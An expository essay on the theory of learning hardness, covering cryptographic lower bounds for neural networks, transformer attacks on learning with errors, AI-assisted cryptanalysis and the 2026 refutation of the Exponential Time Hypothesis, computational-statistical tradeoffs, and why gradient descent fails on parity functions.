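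To see why no cleverer method can help if the function really is pseudorandom, suppose some fast learner succeeds. Whatever the key, it outputs with probability at least 90 percent a rule whose error is at most 10 percent. Now take a sealed box that computes either the pseudorandom function with a random key or a truly random function. The learner gives us a way to find out which:

1. Feed random inputs into the box and record the outputs, until there are as many examples as the learner needs.
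2. Run the learner on these examples to get a rule h.
3. Feed 100 new random inputs into the box and count how often h predicts the output correctly.
4. Answer "pseudorandom" if h is right at least 75 times, and "random" otherwise.

If the box contains the pseudorandom function, h will usually be right about 90 times or more. If the function is truly random, the earlier outputs carry no information about the new ones, so h will be right about 50 times. Its chance of reaching 75 is then less than one in a million. Every step is fast, so the procedure would quickly distinguish the two functions, which contradicts the assumption that the first is pseudorandom.

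The argument doesn't depend on the form of h, so switching to a larger network or another kind of rule can't help. But the argument needs h to be quick to evaluate, because step 3 evaluates it 100 times. Servedio makes this a condition of efficient learning. Without that condition, a learner could store the examples and postpone the search through all the keys until someone asked for a prediction.

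Neural networks of polynomial size can compute any function that a Boolean circuit of polynomial size can, including a pseudorandom function. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no fast learning algorithm can learn every function that such networks can represent. This result makes the argument about ciphers in Valiant's 1984 paper rigorous.

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant extended the argument to much simpler targets by using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore produce unlimited training examples by encrypting random messages and labeling each encrypted message with the last bit of the original. The target rule is "decrypt this and give the last bit". A fast learner for any class that contains this rule could use the attacker's examples to read the last bits of other people's messages.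 For the RSA cryptosystem, that would be enough to recover the whole message.

The target rule can be simple because the input can include part of the computation, already done. RSA decryption raises the encrypted number c to a secret power and takes the remainder after division by a public number N. Kearns and Valiant included in the input the remainders of c, c², c⁴, c⁸ and so on, which anyone can compute. The rule then only has to multiply the ones that the secret key selects. A threshold network with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many nodes can do this. So if RSA is secure, no fast learner can do even slightly better than guessing on every such network.

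The inputs in this proof are encrypted numbers and their powers, which is an unusual distribution. Blum describes a related proof with uniformly random input bits. The target network contains a short secret and expands it into a long string of pseudorandom bits. Part of the input specifies a position in the string, and the network outputs the bit there. A learner that could predict bits at positions it had not seen could distinguish the string from truly random bits. If factoring large numbers is hard, this rules out fast learning of AND/OR networks whose number of layers grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

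### ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs

Ordinary ReLU networks can be hard to learn even when the inputs come from a well-behaved distribution, which theorists had hoped would make learning easier. The usual choice is the standard Gaussian, in which each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve centered on zero. For this distribution, Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi (2021) and then Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka (2022) proved that two hidden layers are enough to make learning hard. Shuchen Li, Ilias Zadik and Manolis Zampetakis (2024) proved a similar hardness result for one hidden layer when the labels contain a little noise.

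| Proof | Network | Inputs and labels | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Vardi | ReLU, two hidden layers | Gaussian, exact labels | Predicting local pseudorandom generators |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU, two hidden layers | Gaussian, exact labels | Learning with rounding |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | Gaussian, slightly noisy labels | Finding nearly shortest vectors in lattices |

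These theorems rule out algorithms that can learn every such network to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, even when the learner can output any rule that is quick to evaluate.

A local pseudorandom generator starts from a secret string of bits. It computes each output bit by applying a fixed, public formula to the bits at a few positions in the string. In Daniely and Vardi's proof, the input specifies these positions, and the network stores the secret in its weights and applies the formula to the bits at those positions. They assume that for a suitable formula and random positions, no fast algorithm can tell polynomially many such outputs from coin flips.

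In learning with rounding, the secret and each input are lists of whole numbers. The rule multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, takes the remainder after division by a fixed number q, and rounds the remainder to one of a few values. The rounding hides enough information that no one can find the secret with ordinary algebra.

Both problems have inputs made of separate symbols, so the proofs have to convert them into Gaussian numbers. When the symbols are bits, each bit sets the sign of a coordinate, and an attacker draws the coordinate's size at random from the bell curve, so the result has exactly the Gaussian distribution. The output of a network that reads only the signs would have to jump when a coordinate crosses zero, and ReLU networks can't do that. Daniely and Vardi solved this by making the network's output shrink gradually to zero as any coordinate approaches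 zero. The attacker knows the sizes of the coordinates and can shrink the original label in the same way, so it can produce correct examples without knowing the secret. A learner that did well on these Gaussian examples would break the generator.

Chen and colleagues refined this conversion. They also proved a limit on learning networks with some fixed number of layers when the learner can choose its own inputs.

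There are fast algorithms for smaller or simpler networks. In 2023 Chen and others gave one for networks with a single hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of hidden units and requires no assumptions about the weights. Earlier algorithms handle larger hidden layers if the units' weights are different enough from one another. For deeper networks, a 2020 algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka takes time polynomial in the number of inputs but at least exponential in the size of the network. So the hardness proofs apply only to networks that grow with the number of inputs, and not to a deep network with a few hidden units and a million inputs.

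### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

Photographs don't spread out in every direction as Gaussian inputs do. Nearly all random arrangements of pixels look like static, and small changes to a real photograph, such as a shift in lighting, move it in only a few directions. Many researchers therefore assume the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

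In 2024 Bobak Kiani, Jason Wang and Melanie Weber found that neural networks can still be hard to learn when the inputs lie on such a surface, even if it has a low dimension and a limit on how sharply it bends. A curve has only one dimension, but a very long one can wind gently through a space with n dimensions and pass near all 2^n corners of a cube. The corners correspond to strings of n bits, so the cryptographic proofs for bits also apply to inputs on the curve.

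They also proved that learning becomes easy if the surface has limited volume. Random examples then cover it densely, and a learner can predict the value at a new point from nearby examples. This approach is efficient only when the dimension is small. Covering a 20-dimensional cube at intervals of a tenth of its width would take 10^20 points, so even favorable geometry may not explain how a network learns from a million photographs. Kiani and colleagues suggest that real data may fall between their two cases, with a geometry that varies across regions.

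### How common are the hard networks?

All the cryptographic proofs use a target whose weights hide a secret. To derive a limit on speech recognition from them, someone would have to show that the rule connecting sounds with words also hides such a secret.

In 2023, Daniely, Nathan Srebro and Vardi showed that, under the same assumption about local pseudorandom generators, learning ReLU networks with two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs remains hard even after a small amount of random noise is added to the weights. The hardness of learning these networks therefore doesn't depend on exact weight values. But in another paper that year, they showed that for any fixed number of layers and any fixed error, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn most networks whose weights are entirely random, though the running time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

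The rules behind speech and photographs are neither random networks nor ciphers, so neither result settles how hard they are to learn. Experience with a single threshold node suggests that worst-case hardness can predict practice poorly. Fast algorithms can find a threshold rule that fits all the examples if one exists. Otherwise, finding the threshold rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, and Daniely proved in 2016 that improper learning, which lets the algorithm output other kinds of rules, doesn't help either. Daniely's theorem assumes, as Blum explains, that certain random systems of logical equations are hard to tell from pure noise. Under that assumption, no fast algorithm can always distinguish coin-flip labels from labels that some threshold rule gets at least 90 percent right. Yet people fit threshold rules to imperfect medical and financial data every day, with useful results.

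Blum concludes that the problems on which deep learning succeeds are clearly not worst cases, and he considers what makes them easier a major area of research. He infers this from the networks' success, since the theory offers no test for telling easy data from hard data in advance. The theorems do apply to a network trained to decrypt using examples of messages and their encrypted versions, and they apply equally to human code breakers.

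### Transformers that look for secrets

Researchers have tested neural networks on one of these cryptographic problems, called learning with errors (LWE). It resembles learning with rounding, except that each label contains a small random error instead of being rounded. The secret is a list of n whole numbers. Each example consists of another list, chosen at random, and a label. The label is the remainder when the sum of the products of matching numbers in the list and the secret is divided by q, plus the error. For example, if q is 17 and the secret is (1, 0, 1), the list (5, 9, 14) gives 5 + 14 = 19, which leaves the remainder 2, and an error of 1 makes the label 3. Without errors, ordinary algebra would recover the secret from little more than n examples.

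In 2022 Emily Wenger and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the label from the list. Their method, SALSA, recovers the secret from the partly trained network's outputs on chosen inputs, and works even if the network predicts only slightly better than chance. The first version recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, of which at most four were 1 and the rest 0. A 2023 version reached 350 entries with up to 60 ones. Later versions reached 512 entries in 2023 and 1,024 in 2024, again for secrets that were mostly zeros.

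The improvement came largely from preparing the data, so the transformer was one part of a larger attack. The 2023 version needed only about four original examples per entry of the secret. It combined these into millions of training examples and processed them with lattice reduction, a standard code-breaking technique that makes the numbers in the lists smaller.

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *TAPAS*, judge that AI attacks on LWE match or beat classical ones for certain parameter settings. One setting uses the dimensions of Kyber, the encryption scheme that became the US standard ML-KEM, but with far fewer nonzero entries in the secret. SALSA and a statistical attack called Cool & Cruel took 28 to 36 hours to recover 512-entry secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries. A standard attack, which looks for an unusually short vector in a lattice, recovered none in more than 1,100 hours.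 Another classical method, a meet-in-the-middle search, took less than an hour on the easier problem of telling whether the labels are random, but it worked only for secrets with up to four nonzero entries.

These experiments show that a transformer can help find a secret that a standard method misses. But Cool & Cruel does not use a neural network, so the advantage comes at least partly from exploiting the many zeros. None of these transformers recovered a secret of the kind that ML-KEM uses. In the 512-entry version of ML-KEM, about 350 entries of the secret are nonzero on average. The attacks on longer secrets also used values of q far larger than ML-KEM's 3,329, which makes the secret easier to find.

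### The cryptographic assumptions in December 2026

AI systems have also searched for new mathematical attacks on the problems that these theorems assume are hard. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack recovered the key of a small challenge version in under four hours on one server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). It exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice and does not extend to lattice cryptography in general.

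The second attack targeted a weakened AES-128 with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. It is 200 to 800 times as fast as an earlier attack but still requires an impractical number of chosen messages. Full AES-128 remains a plausible example of a pseudorandom function.

AI also found flaws in how some schemes use sound assumptions. In August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reported failures in eight published constructions. One was a commitment scheme that used a structured form of learning with rounding. Such a scheme should work like a sealed envelope, fixing the message inside, but the person who sealed this one could open it to reveal any message. All eight failures lay in the constructions, not in their underlying assumptions, so they give no reason to doubt the theorem of Chen and colleagues.

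At the end of November, Anthropic released a more far-reaching result, a quantum algorithm for certain forms of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. These structured versions of LWE use algebraic patterns in the lists of numbers to make encryption more efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as about n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed. This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

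The algorithm does not threaten current encryption. ML-KEM, which Chrome and Safari support, keeps n at 256 and gains security by adding blocks. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm's advantage appears only when n is far larger. The review group estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

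Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The review group regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The hardness theorems for ReLU networks in the table use unstructured problems, so the new algorithm does not affect them. Even a theorem based on Ring-LWE would limit learners that run on ordinary computers, which people use to train networks.

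The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October led to attacks that run on ordinary computers. The review group describes those on structured lattices as slightly subexponential. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, extends one of them to unstructured LWE under additional conditions. The refutation also implies that the secret of a local pseudorandom generator can be found in subexponential time. But all these running times grow faster than any polynomial, and the theorems on ReLU networks assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists. The theorems would not be evidence that learning takes fully exponential time.

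Kearns and Valiant's theorem depends on RSA being hard to break. A large quantum computer could break RSA with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, but nobody has built such a machine. In late November, rumors spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that an Anthropic engineer had used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number, but by coordinating computing power rather than with a new algorithm. US agencies said on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed findings about "some cryptography currently in use", without naming any. Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence of a break as of December 5.

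A polynomial-time attack on one of these problems would invalidate the hardness results that depend on it, but the same conclusion might still hold for other reasons. For ReLU networks with two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs, the known proofs would all fail only if both learning with rounding and local pseudorandom generators were broken. Even then, someone would have to find a fast algorithm for learning those networks.

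## Exchanging more examples for less computing time

The hardness theorems based on cryptography hold no matter how many examples the learner has. For some other rules, a few examples are enough to determine the rule, but finding it from so few takes very long. With many more examples, a learner can skip that search and find the rule quickly. Theorists call this a computational-statistical tradeoff.

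A learner can use more examples to avoid a long search when a short secret expands into a long pseudorandom string, as in the previous section. Suppose the secret is a 128-bit key, the string has 100,000 bits, and each example gives the bit at a random position. As with AES-128, 1,867 examples are enough to determine a key with an error of at most 5 percent, but finding that key could require trying 2^128 keys. A fast learner cannot exploit the key, so it has to guess every bit it has not seen. After 1,867 examples, it is wrong about 49 percent of the time. After about 230,000 examples, it has seen 90 percent of the string, and its error falls to 5 percent.

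### From a question in 1989 to NP-hardness

In 1989, Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved that the VC dimension determines how many examples a learner needs. Their proof lets the learner search through every rule in the class. At the end of their paper, they suggested that the number of examples might trade off against the computation needed to find a rule that fits them.

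Scott Decatur, Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron found the first such tradeoffs in 2000. They constructed a class with a small VC dimension for which a fast learner needs far more examples than a slow one, and proved that this larger number is enough for the fast learner. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions. Later papers similarly assumed that random instances of some problem are hard.

P ≠ NP is a weaker assumption, but it concerns only worst cases, so it is difficult to use in learning theory, where a learner sees random examples and is judged only by its average error. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) overcame this difficulty in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* by hiding the solution of a hard puzzle in the rule to be learned. The randomness then affects only which parts of the solution the learner sees.

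### A rule that spells out the solution to a puzzle

The construction starts with a 3-SAT logic puzzle with n variables, each 0 (false) or 1 (true). A solution is a string of n bits. If there are several, the construction uses the first in dictionary order. An error-correcting code turns this string into a longer one of cn bits, where c is a constant. The extra bits make it possible to recover the solution even if a small fixed fraction ε* of the longer string is wrong.

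Each input to the learning problem specifies a puzzle and a position. The concept class has one rule for each puzzle. If the input is for the rule's own puzzle, the rule's output is the bit at that position of the encoded solution, with 1 meaning "yes". For any other puzzle, the output is "no". If a puzzle has no solution, its rule's output is always "no".

For example, suppose the puzzle has variables a, b and c and two conditions, "a or b" and "c or not a". The first solution in dictionary order is 010. A simple code that writes every bit three times turns this into 000111000. The rule for this puzzle therefore answers "yes" at positions 4, 5 and 6 of this puzzle and "no" on all other inputs. (The actual construction uses a better code, because three errors in the same place would defeat this one.)

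The VC dimension of the class is 1. A single input, such as position 4 of the example puzzle, can get either label, because that puzzle's rule answers "yes" and other rules answer "no". But the class cannot shatter two inputs. If they name different puzzles, no rule answers "yes" to both. If they name the same puzzle, that puzzle's rule gives one pair of answers and every other rule answers "no" to both, so at most two of the four labelings occur.

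A slow learner needs at most 93 examples to reach an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence, however many variables the puzzle has. A single "yes" example identifies the puzzle the rule belongs to. The learner can then try all 2^n assignments, find the first solution and reproduce the rule exactly. If none of the examples is a "yes", it answers "no" to everything, which is accurate enough when "yes" is rare.

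A fast learner can ignore the puzzle and memorize. It answers "yes" on exactly those inputs that it has seen with the label "yes". Each rule answers "yes" on at most cn inputs, so for a given target this learner has at most 2^(cn) possible outputs. The argument for finite classes then shows that

m ≥ (1/ε)(cn ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough. With 1,000 variables and a code that doubles the length of the solution, that is about 27,800 examples for the same error and confidence. The learner only has to read through them once. With 93 examples, it might have to try 2^1000 assignments, a number with 302 digits.

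### Solving the puzzle with the help of a learner

Suppose a better learner were fast and needed only 20 examples. We could then use it to solve a puzzle. We first pick 20 random positions in the puzzle's encoded solution. We don't know the bits at those positions, but there are only 2^20 ways to fill them in, about a million, so we can try them all. For each way, we run the learner on the 20 examples, use its hypothesis to predict the bit at every position, decode the result and check whether it solves the puzzle.

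One of the million fillings is correct. In that run, the learner gets a genuine sample of the puzzle's rule, so its hypothesis is probably wrong at no more than a fraction ε* of the positions. The decoder corrects those mistakes and returns the solution. This step is needed because a PAC learner is only approximately correct, and an assignment with even one wrong bit may fail to solve the puzzle. Wrong fillings only add running time, because the final check rejects every false solution.

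With m examples, the number of runs is 2^m. If m grows no faster than log n, then 2^m is at most a polynomial in n, so the procedure solves the puzzle in polynomial time with high probability. The class RP consists of the problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve in this way, sometimes missing a solution but never accepting a false one. Most computer scientists believe that RP equals P and therefore differs from NP.

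Blanc and colleagues summarize their basic result as a consequence of P ≠ NP, but the formal version assumes RP ≠ NP because the procedure picks positions at random. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time learner can reduce its error on this class to ε* with on the order of log n examples. On the order of n examples are enough for a polynomial-time learner, but the result does not rule out one that needs only √n examples.

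Stronger assumptions narrow the range. In each case, a slow learner needs only a fixed number of examples for a given error and confidence.

| Assumption | What no learner can do | Enough for a fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| RP ≠ NP | Succeed in polynomial time with order log n examples | Order n examples |
| Randomized ETH: for some c > 0, no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) | Succeed in time 2^(δn) with δn examples, for some constant δ > 0 | Order n examples |
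| Some problem in NTIME(p(n)) takes every randomized algorithm time 2^(order p(n)) | Succeed in time 2^(δp(n)) with δp(n) examples, for some constant δ > 0 | Order p(n) examples |

NTIME(p(n)) contains the yes/no problems that a computer could solve in about p(n) steps if it guessed correctly at every choice. Trying every sequence of guesses takes about 2^p(n) steps, and under the last assumption, some problem in NTIME(p(n)) can't be solved much faster. The polynomial p(n) can be arbitrarily large. If it is n^100, a fast learner needs on the order of n^100 examples, even though the class still has VC dimension 1.

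Blanc and colleagues also proved a version in which all inputs are equally likely. The rule's output now depends only on the position in the input, not on the puzzle the input names, and is always a bit of the hidden solution. The VC dimension can then be as high as n, so the theorem guarantees a gap between slow and fast learners only if p(n) grows faster than n.

### Learning and the question of RP versus NP

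Leonard Pitt and Valiant observed in 1988 that if RP equals NP, finding a rule that fits the data would be easy for almost every class that theorists study. A polynomial-time learner would then need only a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension (for a fixed error and confidence).

The converse follows from the puzzle class. Its VC dimension is always 1, so any formula that depends only on the VC dimension gives a constant number of examples. If RP differs from NP, no fast learner can learn this class from a constant number of examples. So RP equals NP exactly when every class of the kind Pitt and Valiant considered has a fast learner that needs few examples.

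Earlier NP-hardness results, such as the one for three-term DNF formulas, restricted the form of the learner's hypothesis. Blanc and colleagues' proof uses the hypothesis only by evaluating it, so it also covers improper learners, whose hypotheses can take other forms. In 2008 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao had given reason to think this impossible. They studied proofs that turn a puzzle into several learning problems and then use the resulting hypotheses only by evaluating them. They showed that if such a proof derived the hardness of improper learning from RP ≠ NP, it would imply the collapse of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes above NP that most theorists believe to be endless.

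Blanc and colleagues' proof is of this type, but it applies only to learners that use few examples. If we label a million endless streams of examples about the same puzzle by coin flips, no stream as a whole will follow a rule in the class. But a learner that stops after 20 examples sees only the first 20 labels, and in about one stream in a million those labels match the true solution. A learner that uses thousands of examples will almost certainly never get a stream whose labels all match, so the proof fails for such learners.

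The theorem therefore rules out fast learning from few examples, and only for the worst puzzles. If an ordinary solver can solve the puzzle quickly, a learner can find the rule quickly from its first "yes". The theorem does not make any class hard for a learner with unlimited data. The rules in the puzzle class are also not too complicated for a network to represent, since a decision tree with on the order of n nodes can compute each one.

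### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) in the worst case. Algorithms faster than trying all 2^n assignments already existed. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) mentions one from 1985 whose running time still grows exponentially, roughly as 1.618^n.

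OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic released its own paper on the same day. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), models at both companies had found their algorithms on October 16. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both papers prove the same running time,

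2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

where O stands for "at most a constant times". The algorithms even count the solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only just. Leaving out the constant and using logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66n when n is 2^100 and 0.13n when n is 2^10,000.

Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that Anthropic's method first turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every two nodes share a string of bits. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of its strings. The number of solutions is the sum, over all possible strings, of the product of the nodes' numbers. With S shared bits in total, adding up these products directly takes about 2^S steps.

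The algorithm saves time by rewriting the conditions linking the nodes as a sum of positive and negative terms that are each quick to compute. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each additional level squares the number of nodes in the original network and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by 1/√2. After j levels, log K has doubled j times, so the exponent per shared bit is proportional to 1/√(log K), which produces the square root in the running time. The factor log log n comes from a preliminary step that breaks formulas with many conditions into sparser ones.

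Shorter proofs soon followed. Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Neither company's algorithm is useful in practice. Anthropic notes in its paper that its bound beats trying all assignments only when the formula has more than 2^8000 conditions. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin compared the algorithm with the best earlier ones. His improvements lowered the size at which it outperforms them to about 2^420 conditions for formulas with as many conditions as variables. For 3-SAT in general, he still estimates that size at 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also proved that methods using the same kind of recursion cannot outperform the earlier algorithms below about 2^6000 variables, however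 well they are tuned.

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the main one tries every assignment if there are fewer than 2^(10 billion) variables. The other, which achieves the stated running time, also tries every assignment if there are fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions.

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem. The bound in OpenAI's has an extra factor of log log n in the exponent but still refutes the hypothesis, and Szeider confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended result. The running times in both Lean proofs are for a simplified theoretical computer. Novaknown reports that in November Carlos Toledo added a machine-checked bound for a model of an ordinary computer.

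### What remains of the tradeoff theorem

One can infer from these results that Blanc and colleagues' theorem still stands in the version that assumes RP ≠ NP, because the new running time grows faster than any polynomial.

The version that assumes the randomized ETH now rests on a false assumption, since an algorithm that makes no random choices also counts as a randomized one. For 3-SAT puzzles, its conclusion is also false. A learner that has seen one "yes" can use the new algorithm to find the first solution, fixing one variable at a time. It then learns the rule from 93 examples. For large n, this takes less than 2^(δn) time for every constant δ > 0, which is still far from polynomial time.

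The assumption about NTIME(p(n)) needs separate treatment, because the refutation of ETH does not automatically refute it. The usual way of translating a computation of T steps into a formula produces about T log T variables. That extra factor of log T outweighs the saving, which is less than √(log T). But Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that closes this gap for multitape Turing machines, a standard theoretical computer that keeps its memory on several tapes. Any computation of T steps that relies on lucky guesses can be replaced by one without guesses that takes time

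2^(O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T))).

This exponent also grows more slowly than T. Blanc and colleagues state their assumption for Turing machines, so it is false in the multitape model for every p(n) they consider. A similar assumption might still hold for computers that can access any memory cell directly, since simulating such a computer with tapes takes extra steps that could cancel the saving.

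The theorem relies on an argument that a fast learner would yield a fast puzzle solver, and this argument also works with weaker assumptions. Brunner and colleagues recommend the Satisfiability Hypothesis, proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, and prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis because their exponent eventually exceeds n raised to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99.

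If the hypothesis also holds for randomized algorithms, no learner can learn the puzzle class in time 2^(n^0.99) with n^0.99 examples, so a fast learner still needs almost as many examples as before, though not necessarily a fixed fraction of n. The largest gaps hardly change either. If some problem in NTIME(n^100) takes every randomized algorithm more than 2^(n^99) steps, a fast learner needs at least on the order of n^99 examples.

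### Lower bounds whose conjecture has failed

By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Fortnow points out that their conclusions are not necessarily false now, and some have already held up better than others.

Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds on running time proved under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) also hold under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. One example concerns finding a round trip that visits every point of a network drawn without crossing lines. ETH rules out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out exponents such as n^0.49.

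A lower bound for Cluster Editing, by contrast, turned out to be wrong. The task is to split a network into separate groups, each fully connected, by adding or removing at most k links. Under ETH, the running time supposedly had to grow exponentially in k, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. For some related problems, nobody knows whether a faster algorithm exists. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several in which the chosen points must form one connected piece. A natural translation of that requirement into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables, too many for the new algorithms to help.

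A limit of this kind is only as secure as the conjecture behind it, and agreement among experts is weak evidence that a conjecture is true. In the lecture slides *On the Strong Exponential*, Ryan Williams said he believed the strong form of ETH was false, which he noted was the minority opinion. The refutation proved him right. RP ≠ NP is a safer assumption because it is a much weaker claim. It would be false only if a randomized algorithm could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

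A conjecture about very large inputs can also fail without changing anything at the sizes people work with. For a puzzle with 1,000 variables, both of OpenAI's algorithms still try every assignment, so they don't help a learner that has only 93 examples. Giving the learner 27,800 examples, which let it memorize the solution, helps as much as it did before October.

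## What gradient descent can and cannot find

The cryptographic lower bounds apply to every fast learning algorithm. But people train neural networks with gradient descent, which can fail on rules that other fast algorithms learn easily. The standard example is a parity function, which computes whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones.

### Finding a parity with algebra

Suppose each input is 100 random bits and the label is the parity of 10 of them. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the 10 bits, and each gives a different rule. Any two of these rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. After 44 examples, about one wrong rule remains on average. After 51, the probability that any remain is below 1 percent.

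The learner doesn't have to test all these rules. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations, is much faster. Give each bit an unknown, s, that is 1 if the bit matters and 0 if it does not. An example with input bits x₁ to x₁₀₀ and label y then gives the equation

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = y,

in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 107 examples, the equations have a single solution with probability above 99 percent, and finding it takes about a million steps. The method doesn't even use the fact that only ten bits matter.

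Gaussian elimination needs correct labels, because combining equations also combines their errors. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, cites a 2003 algorithm that works even when some labels are randomly wrong. For n bits its running time is 2^(O(n/log n)), only slightly better than exponential.

### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

Gradient descent works with averages, which contain almost no information about which bits a parity uses. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one, a parity is the product of the chosen bits. The correlation between two rules is the average product of their outputs over all inputs, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. Multiplying the parities x₁x₂x₃ and x₂x₃x₄ gives x₁x₄, because the square of any bit is 1. Since x₁x₄ is +1 as often as −1, the two parities have correlation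 0, and the same is true of any two different parities. A guess that includes nine of the ten relevant bits therefore predicts the label no better than one that includes none.

Suppose the loss on an example is ½(f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the network's output and y is the label. The gradient for one weight is the average of (f(x) − y) × g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes as the weight increases. The target affects this gradient only through the average of y × g(x), which is the correlation between the target and g. No function g can correlate strongly with many parities at once, because the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most the average of g(x)², much as the squares of a vector's coordinates add up to its squared length.

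If there are N possible targets, the average squared correlation is therefore at most the average of g(x)² divided by N. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) uses this bound to prove a theorem about networks of any architecture. At any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/N, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. With 1.7 × 10^13 possible targets, the choice of target typically changes the gradient by at most about a four-millionth of G. Averaging over m random examples adds an error on the order of G/√m, which hides this change unless m is at least around 10^13.

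Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on random parities, using ten hidden units per input bit. With inputs of around 30 bits, the networks still did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time, although they were large enough to represent every possible parity.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that parity can be hard to learn even when training has no bad local minima to get stuck in. A bad local minimum is a point where every small change to the weights raises the loss, although a better solution exists elsewhere. The paper studies models built as a tree of small tables, which can represent the parity of all n bits with n − 1 tables. These models have no such minima, but from one starting point, every downhill path begins so nearly flat that the decrease appears only in derivatives of order n/2 or higher.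 Gradient descent uses only first derivatives, so it can't detect these paths from that point.

### Learners that use only averages

Michael Kearns described a broader class of learners, now called statistical query learners, that work from averages and never receive individual examples. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. An oracle then returns some number within τ of the function's average over all labeled inputs. An efficient learner makes at most polynomially many queries and keeps 1/τ at most polynomial.

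Many standard methods fit this description. In the clinic with 20 attributes, the learner can query, for each of the 40 possible conditions, how often a patient is ill but violates it. If the answers are accurate to within 0.0006 and the learner keeps every condition whose answer is at most 0.0006, the resulting conjunction has an error below 5 percent. Kearns wanted learners that tolerate noise, and he proved that any efficient statistical query learner can be converted to work when a fixed fraction of the labels, below one half, is flipped at random.

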